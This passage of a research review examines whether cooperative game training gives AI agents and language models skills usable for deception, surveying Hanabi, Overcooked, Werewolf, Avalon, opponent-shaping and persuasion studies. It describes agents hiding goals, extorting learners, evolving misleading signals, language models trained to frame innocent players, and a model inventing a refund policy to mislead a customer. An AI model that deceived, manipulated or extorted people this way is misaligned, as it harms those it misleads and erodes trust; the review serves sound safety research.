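On a five-by-five grid with the two possible goals in the top corners, the open Alice stepped towards the correct side at once. The secretive Alice went straight up for as long as she could and turned at the last moment, without lengthening her route. Strouse and colleagues then trained Bob to follow Alice, and he took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she was secretive.

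In a second game, Alice could take a key that fitted only the right door, or hide which door was right by making a detour for a master key that fitted both. The secretive Alice made the detour in about half of cases. Bob reached the door before her, or at the same time, in almost every game against an open Alice but in far fewer than half of the games against a secretive one.

Changing the sign of β can therefore make the same training method produce a competitive agent instead of a cooperative one, even with no theory of mind involved. But Strouse and colleagues trained a new Alice for each value of β, so their experiment doesn't test whether an Alice who had already learned to share would learn to hide more quickly.

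Hiding a goal is also easier than lying about it, because planting a false belief, unlike withholding a true one, requires an agent to know what its observer expects. In the table above, a single move carries about 0.14 bits of information about the goal, out of the 1 bit needed to identify it. If the robot swapped its habits and went right for A and left for B, the mutual information between its moves and the goal would be the same, but the moves would mislead anyone who still relied on the old table.

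### High scores without a theory of mind

Whether common-payoff training gives an agent that knowledge is a separate question, which researchers have studied mainly with the card game Hanabi. Players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player gives a hint by naming a colour or a number and pointing out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs, so strong teams have to convey more than the literal content of their hints.

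One way to do this is with a code. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, gives each teammate a number from 0 to 7 that stands for the best thing to do with that teammate's hand, such as playing the second card or discarding the fourth. It adds up the four numbers, divides by 8 and chooses a hint that stands for the remainder. Each teammate can see the other three hands, so all four can work out their own numbers from that one hint. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 1 and 5. They add up to 15, so the remainder is 7. The teammate whose number is 6 works out that the other three numbers add up to 9 and subtracts 9 from 7. The result is −2, which is the same as 6 when counting in eights.

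Another program, WTFWThat, uses a similar code to describe the cards themselves. It averaged 24.89 points with five players and scored a perfect 25 in 91.5% of games. The best learning agent in Bard and colleagues' five-player comparison averaged 16.80 after 20 billion steps of training. Programs that use these codes must track which hands each player can see, but they don't model why a teammate gave a hint or whether a teammate is mistaken. A traitor on the team could ruin everyone's play by signaling one false total, but only because the others know the code.

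Learning agents develop their own, less tidy codes. Bard and colleagues took ten separately trained agents that had each scored at least 20 in two-player games with a copy of itself. The agents did far worse when paired with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any of the others. The hand-written programs were no more flexible. SmartBot, for example, assumes that its partners follow its own rules. When they don't, it can rule out every possible identity for one of its cards.

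In Bard and colleagues' comparison, the best two-player agent was the Bayesian Action Decoder, which tracks beliefs explicitly and averaged 23.92 points. The researchers take this as a sign that tracking beliefs helps. But the agent's designers built the tracking in, so it did not emerge from the pressure to cooperate. The agent also updates its beliefs using its partner's exact policy, which it would not have when playing with a stranger.

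Hu and colleagues use a simpler game to explain why agents trained by self-play do poorly with unfamiliar partners. Two players each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. Agents from separate runs match on one of those nine only by luck, so they average about 0.11. They would do much better choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads them to choose it.

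Other-play trains each agent with a partner that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. If two players must choose the same lever, for example, an agent can't rely on choosing the third one, because its partner's third lever may be a different lever. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners and, in early tests, with people. Other-play improves coordination by exploiting the game's symmetry, so a player can learn to choose the one lever that differs from the rest without considering what the other player believes.

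### Literal hints and implied ones

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control directly how much an agent reads into its partner's behaviour. At the first level, the agent interprets every past move as though the partner had chosen it at random, while assuming that everyone will play well from now on. If π₀ is the random policy and π₁ the policy it is learning, the value of a situation τ is

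V(τ) = E[V^π₁(τ′)],

where the average runs over all the complete histories τ′ that fit what the agent has seen, weighted by how likely they would be if everyone had followed π₀ until now. When a random player says that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green.

Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has a single solution, so agents trained separately should arrive at the same policy and be able to play together. First-level agents averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi without any conventions, so an agent can earn most of the available points without inferring why its partner acted.

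A second-level agent interprets past moves as though a first-level agent had made them. Suppose a green card has a one-in-three chance of being playable, and a first-level partner would point it out 60% of the time if it is playable and 20% of the time if it is not. A first-level agent that receives the hint still thinks the chance is one in three. A second-level agent raises the estimate to 60%, because a first-level partner is more likely to point out a playable card. Third-level agents interpret moves as coming from second-level agents, and so on.

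These probabilities serve the same purpose as the robot's table. Someone who knew how a second-level agent interpreted hints could point out an unplayable green card and expect the agent to play it. A first-level agent would be harder to fool, although an opponent could still choose true hints that happened to suggest the wrong card. Training at the higher levels thus provides a basis for deception, even though nobody in the game has a reason to deceive. This happens because the researchers arranged the levels that way, and ordinary self-play need not have the same effect.

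Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how far players go beyond the literal meaning of hints. They calculate how often a player's cards should fail given only the hints' literal meaning and the visible cards, then subtract the actual failure rate. Pairs of people had a gap of 26.2 percentage points. For agents trained by off-belief learning, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The fifth-level agents played cards that should have failed more often by this calculation (24.1% of the time, against 7.8% for first-level agents) but actually failed less often.

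A large gap does not prove that a player has a theory of mind, since a code like HatBot's would also produce a large gap. The measure could still help researchers study deception. If the player giving hints became a rival and was good at misleading the other player, the other player's cards would fail more often than the literal information predicted, and the gap would turn negative. Researchers could give agents from each level the same new incentive to mislead and measure how quickly the gap turned negative.

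People may be easy to deceive in such a test. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed games between people and three older AI partners, two of which chose hints by reasoning about intentions. People played cards with about the same literal risk, 38% to 41%, with all three. Their cards failed as little as 14.4% of the time with a partner that reasoned about intentions, and 34.4% of the time with the one that did not. People seem to have kept reading meaning into that partner's hints, which contained little of it.

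The agents that play best with people have mostly learned from people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two such agents played Hanabi with unfamiliar human partners and did better overall than experts with more than 500 hours of experience, though the experts kept a clear lead when they played with other experts. According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents that avoid conventions play well with each other but fail with partners who use them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) still described smooth coordination with people as an open problem, and released 3,079 human games for others to learn from. An agent trained on such games does not start from scratch, so any insight it has into human players may come from the data instead of from practice at cooperating.

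### What agents learn about different partners

An agent trained with one fixed partner has no reason to learn about partners in general, so Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) varied the partners in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their agents played the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. Each partner was fast or slow at preparing ingredients and at serving soup, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. The agent had a memory, but its only reward for learning about its partner was the shared score.

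The researchers then tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a linear classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of a game, but it improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The agents also used what they had learned, giving new partners the job that suited them and changing a partner's job if its strengths switched halfway through a game. Even agents that could not see their partners adapted to them, delivering soup at a rate of 9.43 on the researchers' scale, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner.

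Agents that could not assign jobs stored much less information about their partners, less even than agents that had only ever met one partner. In this game, being able to steer a partner made it useful to understand that partner. This weakens the hope that cooperation will teach agents to understand others without teaching them to manipulate others.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and also trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the game. A classifier could identify from the agent's memory whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, but could not do this for an agent that had trained in many kitchens but only with itself. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to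 do its share, while with a novice it filled the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. In games with 73 people, the agent outscored every other method that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Common-payoff training can thus produce a model of a partner if partners vary and the agent has to adjust to them. These agents modelled their partners' competence. Zhang and colleagues say that their agent's memory captures a partner's broad skill but not its specific intentions. One would not expect the agents to represent false beliefs either, because both cooks can see almost everything in an Overcooked kitchen.

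Neither team tried reversing the reward, though the experiment would be easy to run. Mon-Williams and colleagues could reward their agent for making its partner less productive and measure how quickly it learned to give each partner the wrong job. If it learned faster than an agent that had practised alone, it would be using a model it had built through cooperation to harm its partners. That would be sabotage but not yet deception, because the partners in this game have no beliefs that the agent could make false.

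### Rewards for influencing others

Mixed-motive games can reward an agent for getting its partner to act against the partner's own interests. High scores in these games also may not reflect cooperative ability. *Beyond the high score* (Tesic, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest built on Melting Pot, a collection of social games for artificial agents. The top entries tended to earn their points in situations that did not require cooperative abilities, and some lower-scoring agents were better cooperators.

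Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to encourage coordination in such games in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an agent a bonus whenever its action changed what another agent was likely to do. The agent calculates the bonus by estimating how the other agent would have behaved if its own action had been different.

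Suppose that Bob goes right 90% of the time when Alice goes right and 30% of the time when she stays put, and that she does each equally often. On average, Bob goes right 60% of the time. When Alice goes right, her bonus is the divergence between Bob's actual probabilities and his average ones:

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits.

In games where agents gathered apples and had to look after a shared resource, groups with this bonus earned more total reward. One agent learned to move only when it was pursuing apples, so its movements revealed the presence of apples that a neighbour could not see.

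The formula rewards Alice for influencing Bob, whether or not the influence helps him. If she went right when there were no apples there and Bob followed, she would earn the same 0.33 bits. The signals stayed useful because Bob was also learning, from his own reward. He would have stopped following a signal that led nowhere, and Alice's bonus would have shrunk. This protection against misleading signals is missing when the listener cannot learn, or learns much more slowly than the agent influencing it.

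### Shaping how another agent learns

Opponent shaping extends influence to what the other agent learns. An ordinary learner improves its own strategy while treating its co-player's as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2018) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for the co-player's next learning update. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' strategies and V₁ is the first player's expected payoff, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA player adjusts it to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the co-player is about to make in its own interest. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the first player can choose behaviour that leads the second to learn a strategy that benefits the first.

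In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Two LOLA players learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, because each player's updates took into account that rewarding cooperation made the other more cooperative.

An agent can use the same foresight for extortion, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has exploited it, 7/26 after it has exploited its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, earning 3.73 points per round to its partner's 1.91. If the partner resisted by always defecting, it would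 get only about 1 point per round, so a partner that simply follows its own reward will learn to give in.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu et al., 2022) introduces M-FOS, a successor to LOLA that treats a series of games with a learning opponent as one long game. M-FOS agents learned to extort ordinary learners, but they cooperated when trained against each other. The algorithm and the payoffs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the co-player.

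Later work suggests that extortion and cooperation are stages of one process. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2025), Meulemans and colleagues trained ordinary learners alongside agents that shape how others learn. The shaping agents first learned to extort the ordinary learners. When two shaping agents met, neither could profit from extortion, and they moved towards cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a similar progression in agents that had met many kinds of co-players but were never told how those co-players learn.

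Extortion is closer to manipulation than to deception, because it exploits the way the victim learns and works even if the victim understands it perfectly. These results are still relevant to the willingness to deceive. The shapers that cooperated with their equals could still exploit weaker players, and some had acquired this ability while learning to cooperate. An evaluation that paired them only with each other would not reveal this ability.

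### Robots that evolved to mislead

Deception appeared in two experiments with robots far simpler than these agents. The robots, controlled by small neural networks, searched for food and could switch on a blue light. The researchers bred each new generation from the most successful robots. This method is evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but these robots also started with no knowledge of each other.

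In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano and colleagues varied how much the robots' interests overlapped. When group members were close relatives, or when the researchers selected whole groups, the robots evolved light signals that helped others find food. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, many evolved to light up away from the food, which drew rivals to the wrong place.

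Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, followed the process in more detail. The first robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, they gathered around it. Their lights made the food the brightest place in the arena, and robots evolved to head for the light. A robot at the food then did better if it kept its light off, and later generations flashed less there, though they never stopped entirely. As the lights became less informative, robots gained less by keeping them off, much as deception brings less benefit in McNally and Jackson's model when it becomes common.

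These robots deceived others without a theory of mind. The bright spot around the food appeared by accident, and concealment helped a robot only because others had learned to rely on that light. The receivers' skill therefore gave senders an opportunity to deceive, whatever the senders had practised. Floreano and colleagues' result also supports the view that an agent's incentives largely determine how it uses a signal. The robots in every condition had the same lights and the same kind of network, but only those with conflicting interests evolved to mislead.

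### One agent in both roles

In hidden-role games, an agent has to be able to both cooperate and deceive, because it does not know in advance which it will need to do. Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues trained an agent called DeepRole to play one such game, Avalon, in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019). In the five-player version, three loyal players try to complete missions and two spies try to sabotage them. The spies know each other, but most of the loyal players do not know anyone else's role.

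DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of the special roles and updates these probabilities after every vote and mission. It uses them to decide whom to trust when it is a loyal player, and when it is a spy it uses the same calculation to judge how suspicious each action would look to the others. It did better than human players in both roles, even though it could not talk and, as a spy, could mislead people only through its votes and choices.

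Like the robot's table, DeepRole uses one set of beliefs for opposite aims. But Serrino and colleagues built the calculation into the agent, and it practised as a spy from the start of training. To test whether loyal play alone prepares an agent to deceive, they would have to train it only in loyal roles and then have it play as a spy.

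## Language models trained on cooperative and social games

Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model has already been trained on many stories about card games, alliances and lies, so a game is unlikely to be its first exposure to false beliefs. Training on the game could still make the model better at using what it learned from that text, or more likely to deceive. Researchers can separate the effect of a game from the effect of the earlier training by training copies of one model on different games and comparing the results.

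### One model, three games

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. One copy learned noughts and crosses, another Kuhn poker and a third Mini Hanabi. In noughts and crosses, both players can see everything. Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack. Each of two players holds one card and can bet or pass, so a player with the jack can bluff. Mini Hanabi, the only common-payoff game of the three, shrinks Hanabi to two colours, two ranks and eight cards, and gives both players a point for each card they play correctly.

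Each copy learned by self-play. The method gives each move a credit, which determines how much the move is strengthened. The credit is the player's total reward from that move to the end of the game, minus the average for players in the same seat. For example, if players who move second win 0.1 chips on average and one of them bets and wins 1 chip, the bet gets a credit of 0.9.

The researchers then tested the models on games they had not practised. One was Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game with six cards, two rounds of betting and a shared card that both players see before the second round. The scores below run from 0, for the worst result the researchers observed, to 100, for perfect play. The untrained model's scores and the by-seat scores for the model trained on all three games were converted to this scale from published average winnings.

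| Training | Moving first | Moving second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 29 | 38 |
| Noughts and crosses | 58 | 28 | 43 |
| Mini Hanabi | 37 | 55 | 46 |
| Kuhn poker | 64 | 62 | 63 |
| All three games | 62 | 47 | 55 |

The Hanabi specialist led the noughts-and-crosses specialist by only 3 points, even though the latter had never practised with hidden information. The lead should have been larger if practice with a partner's hidden knowledge prepared a model for poker. The two were also close on Kuhn poker, where the Hanabi specialist scored 41, the noughts-and-crosses specialist 39 and the untrained model 33. The simplest explanation is that any of these games improves general skills, such as planning ahead and choosing a legal move in the required format.

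Transfer in the other direction, from noughts and crosses to Hanabi, supports this explanation. On Mini Hanabi, the untrained model scored 30, the noughts-and-crosses specialist 50 and the Hanabi specialist 56. On a larger version that none of them had practised, the scores were 14, 30 and 34. Noughts and crosses has no partner and no hidden cards, yet practising it produced about four-fifths of the improvement that practising Hanabi did.

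Hanabi practice helped the model when it moved second in Leduc and hurt it when it moved first, a difference that doesn't show in the averages. A player who moves second sees a bet before acting and can ask what it reveals about the other player's card, much as a Hanabi player asks why a teammate gave a hint. Mind-reading may have transferred from Hanabi to Leduc, but the results vary too much to be sure. Yuan and colleagues also trained specialists with parts of their method removed. Of these, the Hanabi specialists scored 48 and 56 when moving second, which fits the pattern, but one noughts-and-crosses specialist scored 50.

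The poker specialist's lead is even less secure. The specialist's average fell from 63 to 32 when each move received the same credit as the whole game, and to 29 when the method pooled the two seats, both below the untrained model's score. The noughts-and-crosses specialist's average ranged from 29 to 50 when only the penalty for long answers changed. Yuan and colleagues report no error bars for these scores, so a gap of a few points between two specialists means little.

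#### The effect of adding Hanabi

The paper's headline gain of 28.7 points on Leduc is for the model trained on all three games, compared with SPIRAL, an earlier model that was trained by self-play on competitive games and scored about 26. The gain over the untrained Qwen3-4B is smaller, at about 16 points.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a copy on the two competitive games alone. Adding Mini Hanabi raised the Leduc score from 30 to 55 but lowered the Kuhn poker score from 48 to 40. The Leduc result is the study's best evidence that cooperative practice helps with an unfamiliar competitive game. But the competitive-only model did worse than both specialists trained on just one of its two games, so its training run may have gone badly. A third game may also have given the model more practice overall, since each game normally contributed 128 records of play to every update.

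Qwen3-8B, a larger version of the model, scored only 7 on Leduc before training, far below the smaller model, and 54 after training on all three games. The larger model probably did not understand poker so much less well than the smaller one. The rules treat a badly formatted answer as a loss, and the researchers also counted games lost to overlong answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer properly.

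Mini Hanabi may also have given the model less practice at mind-reading than the full game would. On every turn, the prompt listed what the other player could know about each of their own cards. The model had to use this information to choose a good hint, but did not have to infer it.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless argue that Hanabi taught the model to recognise intentions. They quote its reasoning about an ambiguous hint: "Maybe they want me to play this card?" In a later task, when a collaborator answered without the usual signal that it had finished, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the collaborator was unsure. Such excerpts are hard to interpret without comparable ones from the untrained model. When placed in a cooperative team that solved maths and science questions, the Hanabi and poker specialists each averaged 81.5%, compared with 79.1% for the untrained model.

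### Why these poker scores barely measure deception

The models' poker opponents followed fixed equilibrium strategies, which no player can exploit, so even a large and reliable gain at poker would not have shown that the models had become better at deception.

Suppose a model moves first in Kuhn poker with a jack, the lowest card. Each player has already put one chip into the pot, and the opponent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. If the model passes and then gives up when the opponent bets, it loses its chip whichever card the opponent holds. If it bluffs by betting a second chip, an equilibrium opponent always calls with the king and calls with the queen one time in three. The bluff's average result is

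½ · (−2) + ½ · (⅓ · (−2) + ⅔ · 1) = −1.

Against an equilibrium opponent, bluffing and passing with a jack both lose one chip on average, because the opponent calls at a rate that makes the two equal. A model that always bluffs with a jack therefore gets the same score as one that never does. The score mainly reflects mistakes, such as folding a king.

The Leduc opponent followed a close approximation of an equilibrium strategy, so the same reasoning nearly holds. A player can lose chips by bluffing badly against it but gains almost nothing by bluffing well. All the models lost chips on average. The poker specialist did best, losing 0.46 chips per game when it moved first and 0.33 when it moved second. Perfect play would lose about 0.09 moving first and win about 0.09 moving second. The models could therefore have improved mostly by making fewer errors.

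A test of deception needs opponents that can be fooled. If an opponent called with the queen only one time in ten, a bluff with the jack would lose 0.65 chips on average instead of 1, and a model that detected this pattern would bluff more. Against an opponent who always called, it would stop bluffing. Yuan and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could test whether the Hanabi specialist learns to adjust its bluffing faster than the noughts-and-crosses specialist.

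### Reading roles and steering votes

In hidden-role games, opponents listen, form suspicions and change their votes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on such games, mainly Avalon and versions of Werewolf. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out.

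Rewarding a model only for winning worked poorly. In Werewolf, its success rate reached about 88% during training but ended near 38%. A win or loss at the end of a long conversation does little to show which remarks helped, and the other players' mistakes can decide the result.

Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded specific skills. They first gave models part of a game's transcript and rewarded them for identifying the hidden roles. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 78%. Other models improved too, and four repeated runs on Werewolf produced gains of 15 to 36 percentage points. The improvement was greatest late in the game. One measure scored how well Qwen2.5-7B's list of suspects matched the real wolves, with 1 being a perfect match. Training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.53 for lists made after the first day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 for lists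 made after the third. This suggests that the model had learned to combine evidence from earlier claims and votes.

To study influence, the researchers trained the model directly in deception. It played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. The model chose an innocent player to blame and earned a reward if the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The rate of votes for the chosen player rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2% to 6% for three other models.

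Influence was easier to teach in Avalon, where players vote on who should go on a mission. The other players voted once, read a message from the trained model, and voted again. Training improved all five models' ability to get the intended result, by 10.6% to 21.3%. Comparing the two votes is a good test of whether a message had an effect, but a message can change votes without misleading anyone.

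#### Villagers that never played the wolf

For a longer experiment, one model controlled all the villagers in a nine-player game. Its reward combined several measures:

R = a · reading + b · influence + c · other successes − penalties.

"Reading" is accuracy in identifying the wolves, "influence" is how much later votes shifted in the direction the speaker intended, and "other successes" include voting out a wolf. The penalties were for invalid answers and for illegally revealing secrets. Winning the game earned no separate reward, but the villagers' win rate still rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers then won between 72% and 96% of games against wolves controlled by nine different models.

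Training a model to play a villager is closer to cooperative training than training it to play a Minion, because villagers share a goal and need to combine what they know. But the published tests put the trained model only on the villagers' side, so they don't show whether learning to expose wolves also made it better at playing a wolf. Zhang and colleagues define the influence reward the same way for both sides, except that the wolves aim to make others suspect innocent players. A model that had learned how a group reacts to accusations might therefore need little further training to use that knowledge to deceive.

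Other parts of a villager's skill would be less useful to a wolf. A wolf already knows who the wolves are, so it doesn't need to identify them. It needs to know what the villagers suspect, and the training did not directly reward working that out.

The villagers may also have had an easier way to find wolves. The villagers were all copies of one trained model, while a different model played the wolves, so a villager could look for players whose writing did not resemble its own. Such a clue would be similar to the private codes that self-play agents develop in Hanabi. The villagers' score for identifying wolves was between 0.52 and 0.64 out of 1, so any such clue was far from perfect. Having the trained model play the wolf among trained villagers would remove this clue. Comparing its performance with that of an untrained model in the same role would test whether its skills carry over to deception.

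Persuasion in this game helped only when the model had some idea of whom to accuse. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, without any further training, to plan how to influence the other players, the villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12%, perhaps because the model persuaded others to act on mistaken suspicions. When the instructions also told it to work out who the wolves were, the win rate rose to 34%.

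The other result concerns the Assassin in Avalon, who can win the game for the evil side at the end by identifying a good player called Merlin. When the researchers trained models in a single role and rewarded them only for winning, the Assassin was the only one of the four roles tested that improved steadily. It learned to say little, often just agreeing with others, and to save its effort for the final guess. The Assassin used its understanding of other players against them without having to persuade anyone of anything false.

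### Does the skill leave the game?

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how a model trained on Hanabi performs on other tasks. They also used a version of Qwen3-4B, but trained it on games played by a stronger model instead of having it play with teammates. Another language model had rated the available moves in those games, and Qwen3-4B received a larger reward for choosing moves with better ratings.

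When the prompt listed what each player could deduce about their cards, training raised the model's average score in the full game from about 4.8 to 12.3 out of 25. Without this list, the model had to keep its own notes on what the other players knew, and its score rose from about 1.7 to 8.3. The second version is closer to practice at attributing knowledge, although the training never rewarded accurate notes. The researchers had found that even without the full list of deductions, models needed to see what teammates had already learned from hints to avoid giving redundant hints.

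They then tested the trained model on a different cooperative task. Ten copies each guessed a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. Each copy was told only whether the total was too high or too low, not how many others were playing or what they had guessed. The win rate over 200 games rose from 61% to 73%, and from 60.5% to 71.5% in a repeat of the test.

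This improvement on an unfamiliar cooperative task may have little to do with understanding other minds. In this game, a group fails if everyone reacts too strongly to the same feedback. When the total is 100 too low, ten players who each add 100 will overshoot by 900. Players can avoid this by making small changes, without considering what anyone else believes.

General improvements probably also explain part of the result. The model became better at answering questions about events in very long texts, and its accuracy on the longest ones rose from 37.2% to 43.6%. It improved slightly at following instructions, but its best performance on competition mathematics stayed the same. Learning to track a long game probably helps a model track a long story, and might also help it keep a lie consistent. Ramesh and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a solitary task, so they can't separate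 this general benefit from a social one. None of their tests involved bluffing or deception, but they call better theory of mind a "double-edged sword" because others could use it for manipulation.

#### Training on theory of mind itself

If games teach theory of mind only indirectly, training on theory-of-mind questions should be more likely to teach it. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this by rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for correctly answering questions about what characters in stories and conversations know or believe. They used three collections of questions and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of collections.

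The copies improved greatly on the collections they were trained on. On one set of yes-or-no questions about false beliefs, one copy's accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. On a fourth collection, which none of them were trained on, the copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. The improvement also did not extend to different questions about the same conversations. When the task was to list the characters who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, the copy that had scored 91.5% got 40.9% overall, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

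Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models instead exploited patterns in the stories, which a program had generated from templates. The scores on nested beliefs support this interpretation. Before training, the model answered 66% of first-order questions correctly but only 34% of fourth-order ones, as one would expect if deeper nesting is harder. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73%, 78%, 87% and 94% on orders one to four, doing best on the order it had never practised. Another copy, trained only on fourth-order questions, fell to 35% on first-order ones.

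By contrast, the three-year-olds in Ding and colleagues' experiment applied what they had learned about mistaken beliefs to a different game. Children may have more experience to connect with the lessons, or the models' lessons may have been too easy to pass with shortcuts. Games could be harder to pass with shortcuts, because a partner's behaviour changes and the player has to act on what the partner believes. The Hanabi experiments do not yet show that this makes a difference.

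All these studies used models with no more than 14 billion parameters. A much larger model might learn more general lessons from the same games because it starts with a better understanding of people, or it might gain less because it already knows most of what it could learn from the games. A small model's failure to generalise is therefore weak evidence that cooperative training is safe for a large one.

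### How rewards change willingness to deceive

The results so far concern skill. The most direct evidence on willingness to deceive comes from training with competitive rewards. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. The model was then trained on the winning message and the reasoning behind it. A second method also trained the model to predict what each reader would think of the two messages.

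The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false claims, and had people verify a sample of its judgements. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Model and problem | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained to predict readers' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading sales claims | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen, election disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
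| Qwen, social-media disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, misleading sales claims | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Llama, election disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Llama, social-media disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Deception usually increased, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was 189%, in Qwen's social-media posts, but the share of posts containing disinformation rose only from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation became less common in Llama's posts.

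The last two columns compare training on winning messages alone with training that also had models predict readers' thoughts, a form of practice at social cognition. With the added practice, deception was higher in three cases, lower in two and unchanged in one, so it did not consistently make the models less honest. The reward for winning seems to have mattered more in this experiment.

Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches became 57% more common after training on winning messages, but the trained model won almost no more customers than before, so more deception did not always persuade more readers. The training may have favoured a confident style that happened to include more exaggeration. El and Zou did not test a cooperative reward for comparison, such as one given when the customer was still satisfied after reading the full product description. If misleading claims also increased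 under that reward, competition could not fully explain the increase.

#### Cooperative rewards without a test of honesty

No published study appears to have trained a language model on cooperative rewards and then tested its honesty. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) come close in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained several models on mixed-motive games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models tended to cooperate before training but became greedy in every game after each learned to maximise its own reward. This suggests that practice in social games does not always make a model more cooperative.

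The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into the training. Leaving aside a discount for time, it strengthens or weakens an action according to

A₁ + β · A₂ · H.

A₁ is how much better the action turned out for the agent than expected, A₂ is the same measure for its partner, H is the total of the agent's earlier gains and losses relative to expectations, and β sets the weight on the product of A₂ and H. Suppose β is 1, A₁ is −0.5 and A₂ is +1. Training then encourages the action if recent play has gone well for the agent (H is +1, so the total is +0.5) and discourages it if recent play has gone badly (H is −1, so the total is −1.5). Models trained this way cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by greedy players.

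These models are conditional cooperators, the kind of partner that makes hidden cheating profitable in McNally and Jackson's model. In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide some coins, and each has a private hand that determines how much the coins are worth to them. They exchange messages before proposing a split, so a player could lie about its hand to get a larger share. But both players see the hands and the proposals before the next round, so the other player discovers any lie before they play again. A model could learn to be truthful in this game simply because lying does not work.

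Researchers could test this by hiding the players' hands from each other after training and counting how often each model misstates its own. They could compare models trained with reciprocity, with selfish rewards, and with a reward equal to both players' combined payoff. Piche and colleagues already describe the combined reward, which makes the game a common-payoff game. If models trained on it stayed truthful when later playing for their own payoff, that would be the first good evidence that cooperative training can make a language model less likely to deceive.

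Such a test would also need to measure how often a model lies separately from how well its lies work. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model that owed a customer a card refund invented a policy that allowed only store credit. Training aimed at honesty made models lie less often. Training on examples graded for deception could make their lies more successful in some conversations, with no clear change in how often they lied. Language models' skill at lying can therefore change separately from their willingness to lie, and counting lies would miss a change in skill.

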